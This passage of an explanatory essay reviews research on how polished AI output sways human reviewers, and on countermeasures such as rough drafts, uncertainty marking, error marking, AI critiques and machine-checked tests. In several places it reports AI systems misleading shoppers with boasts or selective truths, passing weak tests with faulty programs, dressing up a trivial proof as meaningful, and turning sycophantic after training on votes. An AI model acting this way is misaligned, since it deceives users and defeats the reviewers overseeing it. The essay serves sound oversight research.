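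Researchers could use STAR's random assignments to test whether polish affects how long testers continue a conversation. They could instruct the model to answer in a plain style in half of the conversations and a polished style in the other half, then count the turns testers take before stopping. The conversations in STAR averaged 16.4 turns, with a spread of 11.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, about 500 conversations in each style would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two turns. The researchers would need more if each tester held several conversations. They would also have to read what the testers asked, because a tester can probe less deeply with ten polite follow-up questions than with one request for a source.

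## Changing what reviewers are shown

People judged AI-written research much more accurately when they had records of the work as well as the manuscript. Most reviewers of AI output have no such records, but whoever sends them the material can still change its form while asking the same question. Reviewers might see an outline first, a design with some parts left rough, several alternatives, answers rewritten in one style, or a text with its doubtful passages marked.

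### Showing a draft, outline or sample first

In a staged review, people comment on a rough version before they see the finished one. If a finished look makes decisions seem settled, an early draft should bring out objections while the decisions are still open. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems work this way on long tasks. For example, before writing a literature review, a system could produce a bulleted list of themes so the user can remove one. It could also write a single finished paragraph so the user can correct its depth and tone.

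Reviewers shown a list of themes will probably comment on its scope, because it has little wording to comment on. A finished paragraph will probably lead them to comment on the prose, which is useful only if the prose is what needs feedback.

The proposal comes from a study in which 16 professionals wrote instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. Participants said they often had no clear picture of what they wanted. Nobody reviewed a draft, so the study didn't measure depth of critique. Petridis and colleagues describe their proposals as hypotheses that they have yet to build or test. An outline can also hide faults. If a report wrongly claims that a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent fall cancel out, a reader of the outline may see only the heading "Pricing".

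In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) tried making the AI output itself rough because they worried that polished images fix designers on an AI system's first interpretation of an idea. Their image generator, SketchifAI, let nine design students ask for pictures by typing, by sketching, or by sketching and adding short tags. In the two sketching versions, the model also received a hidden instruction to produce something like a coloured-pencil drawing. The students used the pictures as inspiration, then drew their own ideas for app mascots on paper.

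Students drew 68 ideas after sketching, 55 after typing and 54 after sketching with tags. The researchers estimated a 74 per cent probability that sketching alone increased the number of ideas, which is weak evidence. Expert ratings showed no reliable difference between sketching and typing in the variety, originality or quality of the ideas. The study compared ways of giving instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of rough output, and it didn't measure how deeply students criticised the pictures.

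Students enjoyed the sketch-only version less than typing, and some thought the rough pictures were a technical glitch. The researchers had deliberately not told them the roughness was intentional, and now suggest that such tools label it as intentional. Without a label, reviewers may comment on how badly the tool seems to work. There is also little reason to expect that the effort of deciphering a rough picture makes people think harder, since attempts to replicate that effect with hard-to-read fonts have failed.

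### Polishing only the settled parts

A designer can also mix levels of fidelity within one piece of work. On the sign-up form, the name and e-mail fields could appear in their final colours while the payment step is a pencilled box labelled "card now, or after the trial?" Because reviewers tend to treat finished work as settled, the contrast shows them which decisions are open and draws their attention there.

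There is little direct evidence, because most experiments on polish changed the look of an entire design at once. They don't show whether, when a design is part rough and part finished, reviewers find more faults in the rough part, or whether they miss more in the finished part as a result.

The second possibility matters because designers can be wrong about what is settled. If the team regards the payment card as agreed, it will draw that step in final colours and shield it from the criticism it needs. AI output adds another difficulty because a model gives every part the same finish, and some parts may reflect decisions that nobody consciously made. Someone has to find those decisions before making them look open.

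### Showing several designs

*Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people criticise a design more freely when they have seen others. The researchers drew three paper prototypes of a touch-screen heating control. All three had the same functions, but one used dials, one used drop-down lists and one used timelines with sliders. Of 48 students and recent graduates, 36 used one prototype and 12 used all three in turn. Participants then rated what they had used and suggested changes, and those who had used all three could look back at each. The researchers analysed the comments of 24 participants, six from each single-prototype group and six who had used all three.

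The table gives each design's average when people saw it alone, then its average when they saw it with the other two.

| | Dials | Drop-down lists | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 10 | 9.08 → 8.13 | 8.83 → 8.39 | 7.92 → 6.89 |
| Positive comments | 6.42 → 2.67 | 4.75 → 2.17 | 5.83 → 2.33 |
| Negative comments | 1.83 → 2.50 | 1.50 → 4.08 | 1.92 → 5.08 |
| Superficial suggestions | 0.92 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.17 | 1.75 → 0.33 |
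| Substantial suggestions | 2.17 → 1.67 | 1.08 → 2.08 | 2.00 → 1.42 |

All three ratings fell, though the drop for the lists was not quite significant. Positive comments on each design fell by more than half, while negative comments rose for every design, significantly for the sliders. Having three designs to talk about may partly explain the drop in positive comments, but it should have reduced negative comments too.

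The researchers had expected more substantial suggestions, such as allowing more than four temperature changes a day, but found no significant difference. Superficial suggestions, such as brighter colours, fell from about 19 of 50 suggestions to 7 of 38 across the three designs, although only the drop for the sliders was significant. Tohidi and colleagues concluded that usability tests help people identify problems but don't turn them into designers. They also acknowledged that they couldn't be sure how valid the comments were.

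Three of the 12 people who saw all the designs rejected one outright, while none of the other 36 did. The difference is smaller than these headcounts suggest, because each group made 36 assessments. If the three rejections had fallen at random among the 72 assessments, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that all three came from the people who saw every design.

A rough look doesn't guarantee criticism. All the prototypes were hand-drawn, yet people who saw only one gave it an average of 7.9 to 9.1 out of 10 and made fewer than two negative comments. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that showing several alternatives makes it clearer that the team hasn't committed to one design, so people worry less about disappointing anyone. Alternatives also let reviewers compare designs.

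Dow, Fortuna and colleagues (2011), in *Prototyping Dynamics*, separated the effect of showing several designs from the effect of making them. Each of their 84 participants spent 30 minutes alone designing web advertisements for a charity, then met with a partner. Some made three advertisements and showed their partner all of them, some made three and showed the best, and the rest made one. After ten minutes of critique and discussion, everyone made a final advertisement.

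People who had shown three advertisements went on to make final ones that got 1,072 clicks per million views, compared with 735 for people who had made three but shown only their best and 775 for those who had made only one. Judges also rated their final advertisements slightly higher, at 3.89 out of 7 against 3.63 and 3.71. Making three and showing one brought no clear benefit, so the gain seems to come from sharing all three. However, the roughly 80 final advertisements got only 239 clicks in total, so a few unusually catchy ones could account for much of the difference in clicks.

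Dow and colleagues describe critiques as more productive when people shared three designs, but they didn't code the critiques for depth. They counted how often partners took turns speaking, which was 12.1 times a minute in pairs who shared three designs and 9.1 and 8.6 times in the other two groups. The pairs who shared three designs also borrowed more features from each other (32 in total, against 18 and 19), and their reported rapport rose slightly while it fell in the other groups.

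An AI system can produce three plans almost as easily as one, but they may all share a flaw. If three sign-up forms have different layouts but all ask for a card on the first page, comparing them draws attention to the layouts rather than the card request. Length and formatting sway raters even when they compare two AI answers, so alternatives need to be equally polished, or the comparison may favour the best-looking one.

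### Rewriting competing answers in one plain style

Developers could make two AI answers equally polished by having a model rewrite both before a rater sees them. The instructions might ask for short sentences, ban headings and bold text, and set a similar length where the content allows. Rewriting should reduce halo effects and differences in processing fluency. Unlike style control on leaderboards, it changes what the rater sees instead of adjusting votes afterwards. The two wrong answers about the price would both become something like "The price ends where it started, because the rise and the fall cancel out", and the rater could see that they make the same claim.

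The main risk is that the rewriting changes the content. A capable model may correct a mistake, so the rater approves an answer that the original model never gave. It may also add a missing step or drop a justified "probably". Strict instructions may not prevent such changes, judging by the hedged papers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment.

To check a rewrite, a person or a second model can list every claim, number, condition and expression of doubt in the original, make a separate list from the new version, and compare the two to find what was lost or added. Developers should also put some answers with seeded errors through the process to see whether the errors remain. If they discard every pair that fails the check, they may end up with too few complicated answers, so it would be better to repair those pairs by hand.

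Researchers, including Soumik and Bharadwaj and colleagues, have used rewriting to measure how style affects judges, but those experiments didn't test whether raters catch more errors when both answers are plain. They may not, because a false statement in clear, simple prose is still easy to read and believe. Tone is particularly awkward to handle because removing all signs of confidence would take away an overconfident answer's unfair advantage but also hide the honest doubts expressed in a more careful one.

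### Marking uncertain passages

Another approach keeps the polished text and marks the parts most likely to be wrong. The marks should counter the impression that a fluent answer is equally reliable throughout, and help reviewers focus their limited time on the weakest claims. A simple method colours words more strongly the lower the probability the model gave them as it wrote. But a low probability can reflect a choice between synonyms as well as doubt about a fact, so other methods ask the model how confident it is in each claim or compare several answers to the same question.

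Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that colouring numbers by the model's confidence substantially increased the rate at which people spotted wrong information while using an AI search tool to make consumer choices. According to an earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), everyone used the same tool and only the colouring varied. Some people saw low-confidence numbers in red, some also saw high-confidence numbers in green, and the rest saw no colours. The task designed to produce errors suited the highlighting, however, because the model was likely to have low confidence in its wrong numbers.

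Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got a less encouraging result with medical questions. They randomly assigned 192 people to see an AI system's answers with no marking, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or coloured words. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. None of the formats significantly improved accuracy:

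| What people saw | Correct final answers (%) | Agreed with the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Scores for each step | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| Coloured words | 64.8 | 73.0 |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw no marking. They accepted an estimated 57 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 52 per cent without marking, so there is no sign that colouring lowered the false positive rate. Showing a score for each step made people check less. They clicked on links for 32 per cent of questions instead of 56, and searched the web for 25 per cent instead of 34. They may have felt that the scores made their own checking unnecessary.

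The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which is now several generations old. The researchers wanted to reflect how uncertainty scores usually perform, so they didn't select answers with accurate scores. Better scores might help more.

Ranking the marked passages may also help people use their time well. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, gave 18 people five checks each to use on a long AI-written text. In one condition, the U-Lens tool listed the most doubtful passages and explained what might be wrong with each. In the other, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5 per cent of the passages they checked correctly with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but the difference wasn't significant. Nobody reviewed an unmarked text,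 so the study can't show whether marking a text is better than leaving it unmarked.

Six participants worried that concentrating on marked passages broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the rest very carefully. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty, warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the unmarked text. It adds that methods that compare several answers are weakest when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the agreement looks like certainty. These errors are also likely to sound the most confident.

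Whether marking helps therefore depends on how many errors it covers. Suppose reviewers normally find a share $d_0$ of the errors. With marking, they find $d_m$ of the marked errors and $d_u$ of the unmarked ones. If the system marks a share $s$ of all errors, reviewers find more of them overall only if

$$s\,d_m + (1-s)\,d_u > d_0$$

Suppose reviewers normally find 40 per cent of errors, and marking raises this to 80 per cent for the errors the system marks but lowers it to 20 per cent for the rest. Reviewers then find more errors overall only if the system marks more than a third of them. If it marks half, they find 50 per cent, but if it marks a quarter, they find only 35 per cent.

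False alarms are also a problem. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to over-rely on the AI but more likely to reject correct answers. In their own experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people perceived an answer, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was right. The experiment didn't measure how many errors people found.

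Marks that point to supporting evidence carry a different risk, that reviewers will trust the answer too readily. In an experiment with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the facts behind an answer cut checking time by nearly 25 per cent but made students more inclined to believe the answer was right.

### A project plan in two reviews

Suppose an AI system writes a 12-page plan for launching the free trial, with a timeline, a budget and a forecast chart. Before anyone reviews the full plan, a team member turns it into one plain page:

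- Goal: 200 new subscribers in three months
- Assumption: 6,000 people will start the sign-up form
- Assumption: a third of them will finish it, even though it asks for a payment card
- Assumption: one in ten people who try the service will subscribe
- Open decision: whether to ask for the card at sign-up or after the trial
- Open decision: whether the trial should last 14 or 30 days
- Open decision: who can delay the launch if the payment system fails a security check

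In the full plan, the assumption that a third of people will finish the form might appear only in a note under the chart. On this page, a reviewer can see that the goal depends on it. If only a quarter finish the form, the plan yields 150 subscribers instead of 200. The page also presents the payment card as a choice, so a reviewer can object to it without asking the team to redo finished work.

The second review uses the full version because some faults exist only there. For example, the budget may not add up, or the timeline may put the security check after the launch. Reviewers can also check whether the detailed plan follows from the decisions they made in the first review.

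The short page can mislead as well. If the AI system writes it, it may leave out assumptions it didn't recognize as assumptions, so someone should go through the numbers and commitments in the full plan and ask what each depends on. The list also frames the discussion, so reviewers may debate whether a free trial should last 14 or 30 days and never ask whether the company should offer one. The studies of drafts and sketches didn't compare a page like this with a finished plan, so its benefit is still a guess.

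### When the finished version is better

Each of these changes can remove something reviewers need. An outline leaves out evidence, a plain rewrite may lose a useful table, and a sketchy chart can make quantities harder to read, as Wood and colleagues found with circles. To invite changes, a team can draw a chart's title and layout roughly, but it should keep the data precise.

Reviewers may also resent rough work, since both the Auckland students and the professionals who tried AI design tools preferred polish. A client who receives a pencil sketch from a team with access to AI may conclude that the team made no effort. It should help to explain that the work is rough because the team is still open to changes, provided that this is true. If the team has already made its decisions, people who review a deliberately rough draft may spend time on suggestions that nobody will use.

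For some work, the finish is part of what reviewers have to judge. They can't tell from an outline whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, or from a pencil sketch whether the grey hint text on a form is too faint to read. An early draft can still help settle what the letter should mention or which fields the form needs, but reviewers have to see the final wording and colours before the letter or form goes out.

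## Changing what reviewers are asked to do

Some reviews need the finished version, but the organiser can still change the task. Asking reviewers to score a report from 1 to 5 invites a general impression, which polish can easily sway. Reviewers rely less on that impression if they first have to find errors, check claims, give reasons or look at consequences.

### Marking errors before scoring

Some of the best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have to compare texts that all read smoothly. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-evaluated translations of news articles from a 2020 competition. The competition's raters had scored each segment, typically a sentence, from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues instead had professional translators do the following:

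1. Highlight every error in the segment, up to a maximum of five.
2. Label each error's type, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style.
3. Label its severity as major (a real error in meaning or grammar), minor (a smaller imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste).

A formula, rather than the translators, set the overall score. It added 5 points for each major error and 1 for most minor ones, so a lower total was better. A minor punctuation error added 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark got 25. Under this scheme, the confident answer with the wrong price would get 5 points for its one major error, however neat its headings, and a correct answer with two clumsy phrases would get 2.

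The new rankings differed greatly from the competition's. A human translation into German that deliberately paraphrased the text rose from last of ten to third, and one machine system for Chinese to English fell from second to ninth. In the new marks for Chinese to English, the machine translations had only slightly more fluency errors than the human ones (0.59 points per segment against 0.54), but many more accuracy errors (3.75 against 2.44).

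Much of the change in rankings came from using experts. When Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professionals for plain scores from 0 to 6, the rankings were almost identical to those from error marking. The two methods agreed less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. This disagreement matters for training because a reward model learns from judgements of single outputs, not averages over thousands.

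Error marking takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires 951 marked segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Experts also disagree about errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement scores of 0.584 and 0.412 for the two language pairs. These are far from perfect but significantly better than the scores for plain scoring.

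Translators can compare each sentence with the original, so they can catch a smooth but wrong one. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no original to check. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked errors from a list, but an assertive tone still made them mark fewer. Marking errors stops a good impression from outweighing an error the reviewer has noticed, but it doesn't necessarily help them notice it.

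### Rubrics and claim-by-claim checks

A rubric lists the criteria for judging a piece of work and describes good and poor performance on each. It can limit the halo effect by making reviewers score accuracy separately from clarity, but averaging the scores can undo this. A report that gets 5 out of 5 for clarity, organisation and tone but 1 for accuracy still averages 4. A safer rule is to fail any report with a serious factual error, whatever its other scores.

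Many published evaluations don't say what instructions the raters had. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 details of its method. Almost all (98 per cent) named the qualities that raters judged, but only about half included guidelines for judging them. Fewer than half (46 per cent) reported how much the raters agreed, and 22 per cent described a procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details.

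These figures reflect only what authors reported, so some studies may have used careful rubrics without mentioning them. But the coders gave credit for any information, however thin. When a paper reports only that people preferred one model's "quality", a reader can't tell whether anyone checked the facts.

Claim-by-claim checking goes further than a rubric. The reviewer splits a text into separate statements, looks for evidence on each, and labels each statement as supported, contradicted or unsupported. This separates a claim from the persuasive paragraph around it, but people still make many mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to use web searches to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individuals judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote among several people raised this to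 80.6 per cent.

They checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour and a half to check a report with 40 factual sentences. They weren't trained fact-checkers, and experts might well do better.

Checking claims separately also misses omissions and faulty reasoning. Every statement in a report can be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow or the author has left out the main objection. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* sometimes misled customers with true but selective statements, which would pass a claim-by-claim check. Reviewers therefore also need to ask what is missing and whether the conclusion follows from the claims.

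### Asking for reasons

Asking raters to justify their choices might make them think harder, and it gives developers something to inspect. But people can write a convincing justification for a choice they never made. In the experiment Wu reports, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of short AI replies. After some choices, they saw a new page with one reply, described as the one they had selected, and a question about why it was better. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

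Of the 50 people, 39 never objected to the swap. One person chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Justifications for swapped choices were as long as those for real ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer couldn't have identified them by length or writing time.

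The experiment probably exaggerates how little people know about their own reasons. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 per cent of the time, so many pairs must have been close calls that were easy to forget. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the manipulation afterwards, so some may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Some justifications also matched the participant's original choice rather than the reply they were shown. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater compared the replies carefully.

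Professional reviewers' reasons don't always match their scores either. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the text of four reviews of a conference paper. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and an AI reader, we can't say whether the reviewers wrote more kindly than they scored or the AI misread them.

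Reasons are more useful if somebody can check them. A rater who has to quote the faulty sentence and show the correct calculation can't just write "clearer and more accurate". *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a model uses each annotator's critique to rewrite a video caption. If the critique is wrong or incomplete, the problem is likely to show up in the new caption. Writing a critique takes more work than clicking on a preferred answer, and it can't help with a fault that the annotator never noticed.

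Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, though the experiment didn't test this. Criteria written in advance at least can't be rationalisations of a choice the rater hasn't made yet.

### Help from AI-written critiques

An AI system can read a whole document quickly and suggest faults that a tired reviewer would miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden. Reviewers listed every fault they could find, either alone or with eight suggestions from a model.

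Reviewers who had suggestions found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. They also listed about 50 per cent more faults, although most of the extra ones were minor. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of the criticisms made with suggestions valid, and 73 per cent of those made without, so the suggestions didn't noticeably lower the quality of the criticism.

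*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

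CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When a second rater saw its critique of a flagged answer, they lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged.

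False alarms become a bigger problem as the work under review improves. Suppose a share $e$ of the claims in a text are wrong, and a critic flags a share $h$ of the wrong claims and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The proportion of its alarms that are justified is

$$\frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}$$

If 10 per cent of claims are wrong, and a critic flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones, 47 per cent of its flags are justified. If only 2 per cent of claims are wrong, about one in seven of the same critic's flags is justified. Reviewers who keep checking flagged claims and finding no error may start to ignore the critic, even when it is right.

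Newer models still have trouble identifying real flaws. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims that contained a known flaw. A researcher checked a sample of 100 reviews by hand and found that all of them raised some criticism, but only 44 identified the actual flaw. A criticism from a model is therefore weak evidence that it has found the real problem. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose the sounder of two research designs, one of which had a planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. Real proposals should be harder to judge, because they can have several interacting weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison.

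A critique is also polished text, and a confident but wrong one can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement. Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of AI help for people checking facts, focusing on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. On these, the fact-checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while people working alone were right 71.3 per cent of the time. When people saw its explanations, confidence and verdicts, they relied on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence helped without causing over-reliance.

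The best arrangement used the AI fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident and the judgments of people who were shown evidence where it wasn't. This was right on 91.3 per cent of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. The evidence stopped helping as people became more practised, and by then the more leading kinds of help were making them less accurate. A team that uses such a tool would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

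AI tools that critique work should show reviewers passages and sources rather than verdicts, and reviewers should list the faults they find before seeing the AI's critique. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that having people decide before they see AI advice could reduce over-reliance. Reviewers also have to judge which objections matter, something the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do.

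### Judging after the consequences

A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant can say how helpful it seemed, but not yet whether the purchase was a good one. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues delay the customer's rating until a separate model has simulated what happens after the customer decides whether to buy. The simulation must not depend on what the assistant said, so if the assistant claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulator has to check the product's real specifications.

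Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A customer wants an 8K television, and the one on offer has a 30 per cent chance of being 8K. An honest assistant says that the resolution is unknown, so the customer expects buying it to be worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ and doesn't buy. A boastful assistant raises the customer's estimate to 90 per cent, so the customer expects $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, buys the television and leaves happy. A rating based on these expectations is 0.8 higher for the boastful assistant. A rating given once the outcome is known is 0.4 higher on average for the honest one, because the purchase is worth −0.4 on average.

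Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who each shopped with one of two versions of a small Llama 3 model. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

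| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, even though one was leading them into bad purchases. No analysis of those first ratings could have shown which assistant was better without new information.

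The participants only tested the finished assistants, while the training ratings came from a simulated customer. The study therefore doesn't show how well delayed ratings from real people would work as training data. The shop was also unusually simple, with a table that listed every product's true features. The outcomes of advice on medicine or public policy may take years to appear, depend partly on luck, and be hard to simulate. A simulator can also contain the same factual errors as the assistant, which would make bad advice look good.

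### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Where possible, checking an answer without relying on a reviewer's judgement is the strongest protection against being swayed by polish. A test can show whether a program returns the right total for a given input, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Headings and a confident tone don't affect either result.

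People still have to decide what to check. Take the claim that a price ends up where it started after rising and then falling by 20 per cent. Written formally, it says that for every price $p$,

$$p \times 1.2 \times 0.8 = p$$

No sound proof of this exists, because the left side equals $0.96\,p$. But suppose an AI system proves only that the equation holds for some price. The checker would accept the proof, since a price of zero doesn't change. The system could then write a polished summary describing this as a machine-checked result about price changes, and only someone who compared the formal statement with the original claim would notice that the result was useless. Reviewers also have to check the definitions and any assumptions the proof relies on.

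Software tests have the same limitation. The sign-up form could pass a hundred tests, including one that checks that it rejects anyone without a payment card, because the specification requires this. Tests can also be too easy, and a model may learn to pass them with faulty programs, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding some tests from the model, but someone still has to think of good ones.

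Reviewers need more than the ability to run a program. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many planted bugs. They sometimes didn't know the software library involved. For most reports and policy advice, tests can cover only parts, such as the arithmetic in a budget.

### Why product designers recommend the opposite

All these tasks require more effort from reviewers, while the advice for consumer products is to ask users for as little as possible. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback forms in 32 AI products and tested a new one with 13 eBay users, in an eBay-funded project. They recommend thumbs up and thumbs down as the main way to give feedback, followed by an optional list of common problems, kept short, and an optional comment box. They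 argue that users who think they have to explain their vote may leave without voting, and that a vote without an explanation is better than nothing.

That is reasonable advice for a form aimed at unpaid volunteers. A company can use the votes to notice that a feature has suddenly become unpopular, and the comments to learn of problems that nobody anticipated. But Frik and colleagues acknowledge that thumbs can produce a lot of shallow feedback. Some of their participants also looked for another way to report serious problems, because they took the thumbs for a simple popularity vote.

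A thumbs-up or thumbs-down without a comment can be better or worse than no feedback, depending on how it is used. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that one of the causes was a training signal based partly on these votes. The votes would have done less harm if OpenAI had used them to detect problems rather than to train the model.

A company can keep the quick form for all users and pay trained reviewers to examine a random sample of conversations more thoroughly. The sample has to include conversations that got no complaints, since users may have missed errors in them.

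### A protocol for a two-page memo

Suppose an AI system writes a two-page memo advising a government to make AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours. It claims that the rule would apply to 12 companies, cost each of them £200,000 a year, and cost the industry £2 million in total. It adds that a similar rule abroad reduced incidents by 30 per cent. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

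1. **Before reading, write down what the memo has to settle and which faults would sink it.** These might include a wrong account of current law or no definition of "incident". Once the memo has made a good impression, such faults may seem less serious.
2. **List the claims on which the recommendation depends.** The memo may mention a crucial one only in passing, as with the 30 per cent. If the reviewer saw an outline earlier, much of this list may already exist.
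3. **Check those claims against their original sources, and redo the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.** A firm tone can't change what a source says. Here, 12 times £200,000 is £2.4 million, not £2 million.
4. **Check a random quarter of the remaining claims.** A reviewer who chooses freely will choose claims that look doubtful, and polish can make wrong claims look sound. If 4 of 28 remaining claims are wrong, a random check of 7 has a 71 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
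5. **Mark each error's type and severity, then list what is missing.** Separate marks stop good writing from offsetting a serious mistake. Omissions need their own list because there is nothing to highlight. The memo might not mention, for instance, that companies could respond to the rule by looking less hard for incidents.
6. **Ask somebody who hasn't read the memo how the rule would work in practice.** That person might describe what a company would do in the first 72 hours after an incident. The memo can't have influenced this forecast, although the forecast may still be wrong.
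7. **Ask an AI system for objections, with the relevant passages and sources but no overall verdict.** By now the reviewer has an independent list to compare them with. Only objections that the reviewer can confirm should count, because the system will probably raise some whether or not the memo is sound.
8. **Decide according to the faults listed in step 1, and cite the marked errors as reasons.** A serious error in a claim from step 2 sends the memo back, however well the rest reads. Another person can then check the reasons against the text.
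9. **Comment on the wording last.** There is no point improving a sentence that may have to go, but the minister who receives the memo still needs to understand it.

If the memo makes 40 factual claims and the recommendation depends on 12 of them, steps 3 and 4 cover 19 claims. Checking those at 2.4 minutes each takes about 45 minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for all 40. A reviewer with less time could drop steps 6 and 7, but not step 3, the only step that compares the memo's main claims with their sources.

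Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, in other kinds of work, but not the whole sequence. A team that plans to review many memos could test the protocol by planting a few errors in one memo and comparing how many its reviewers find with and without the protocol.
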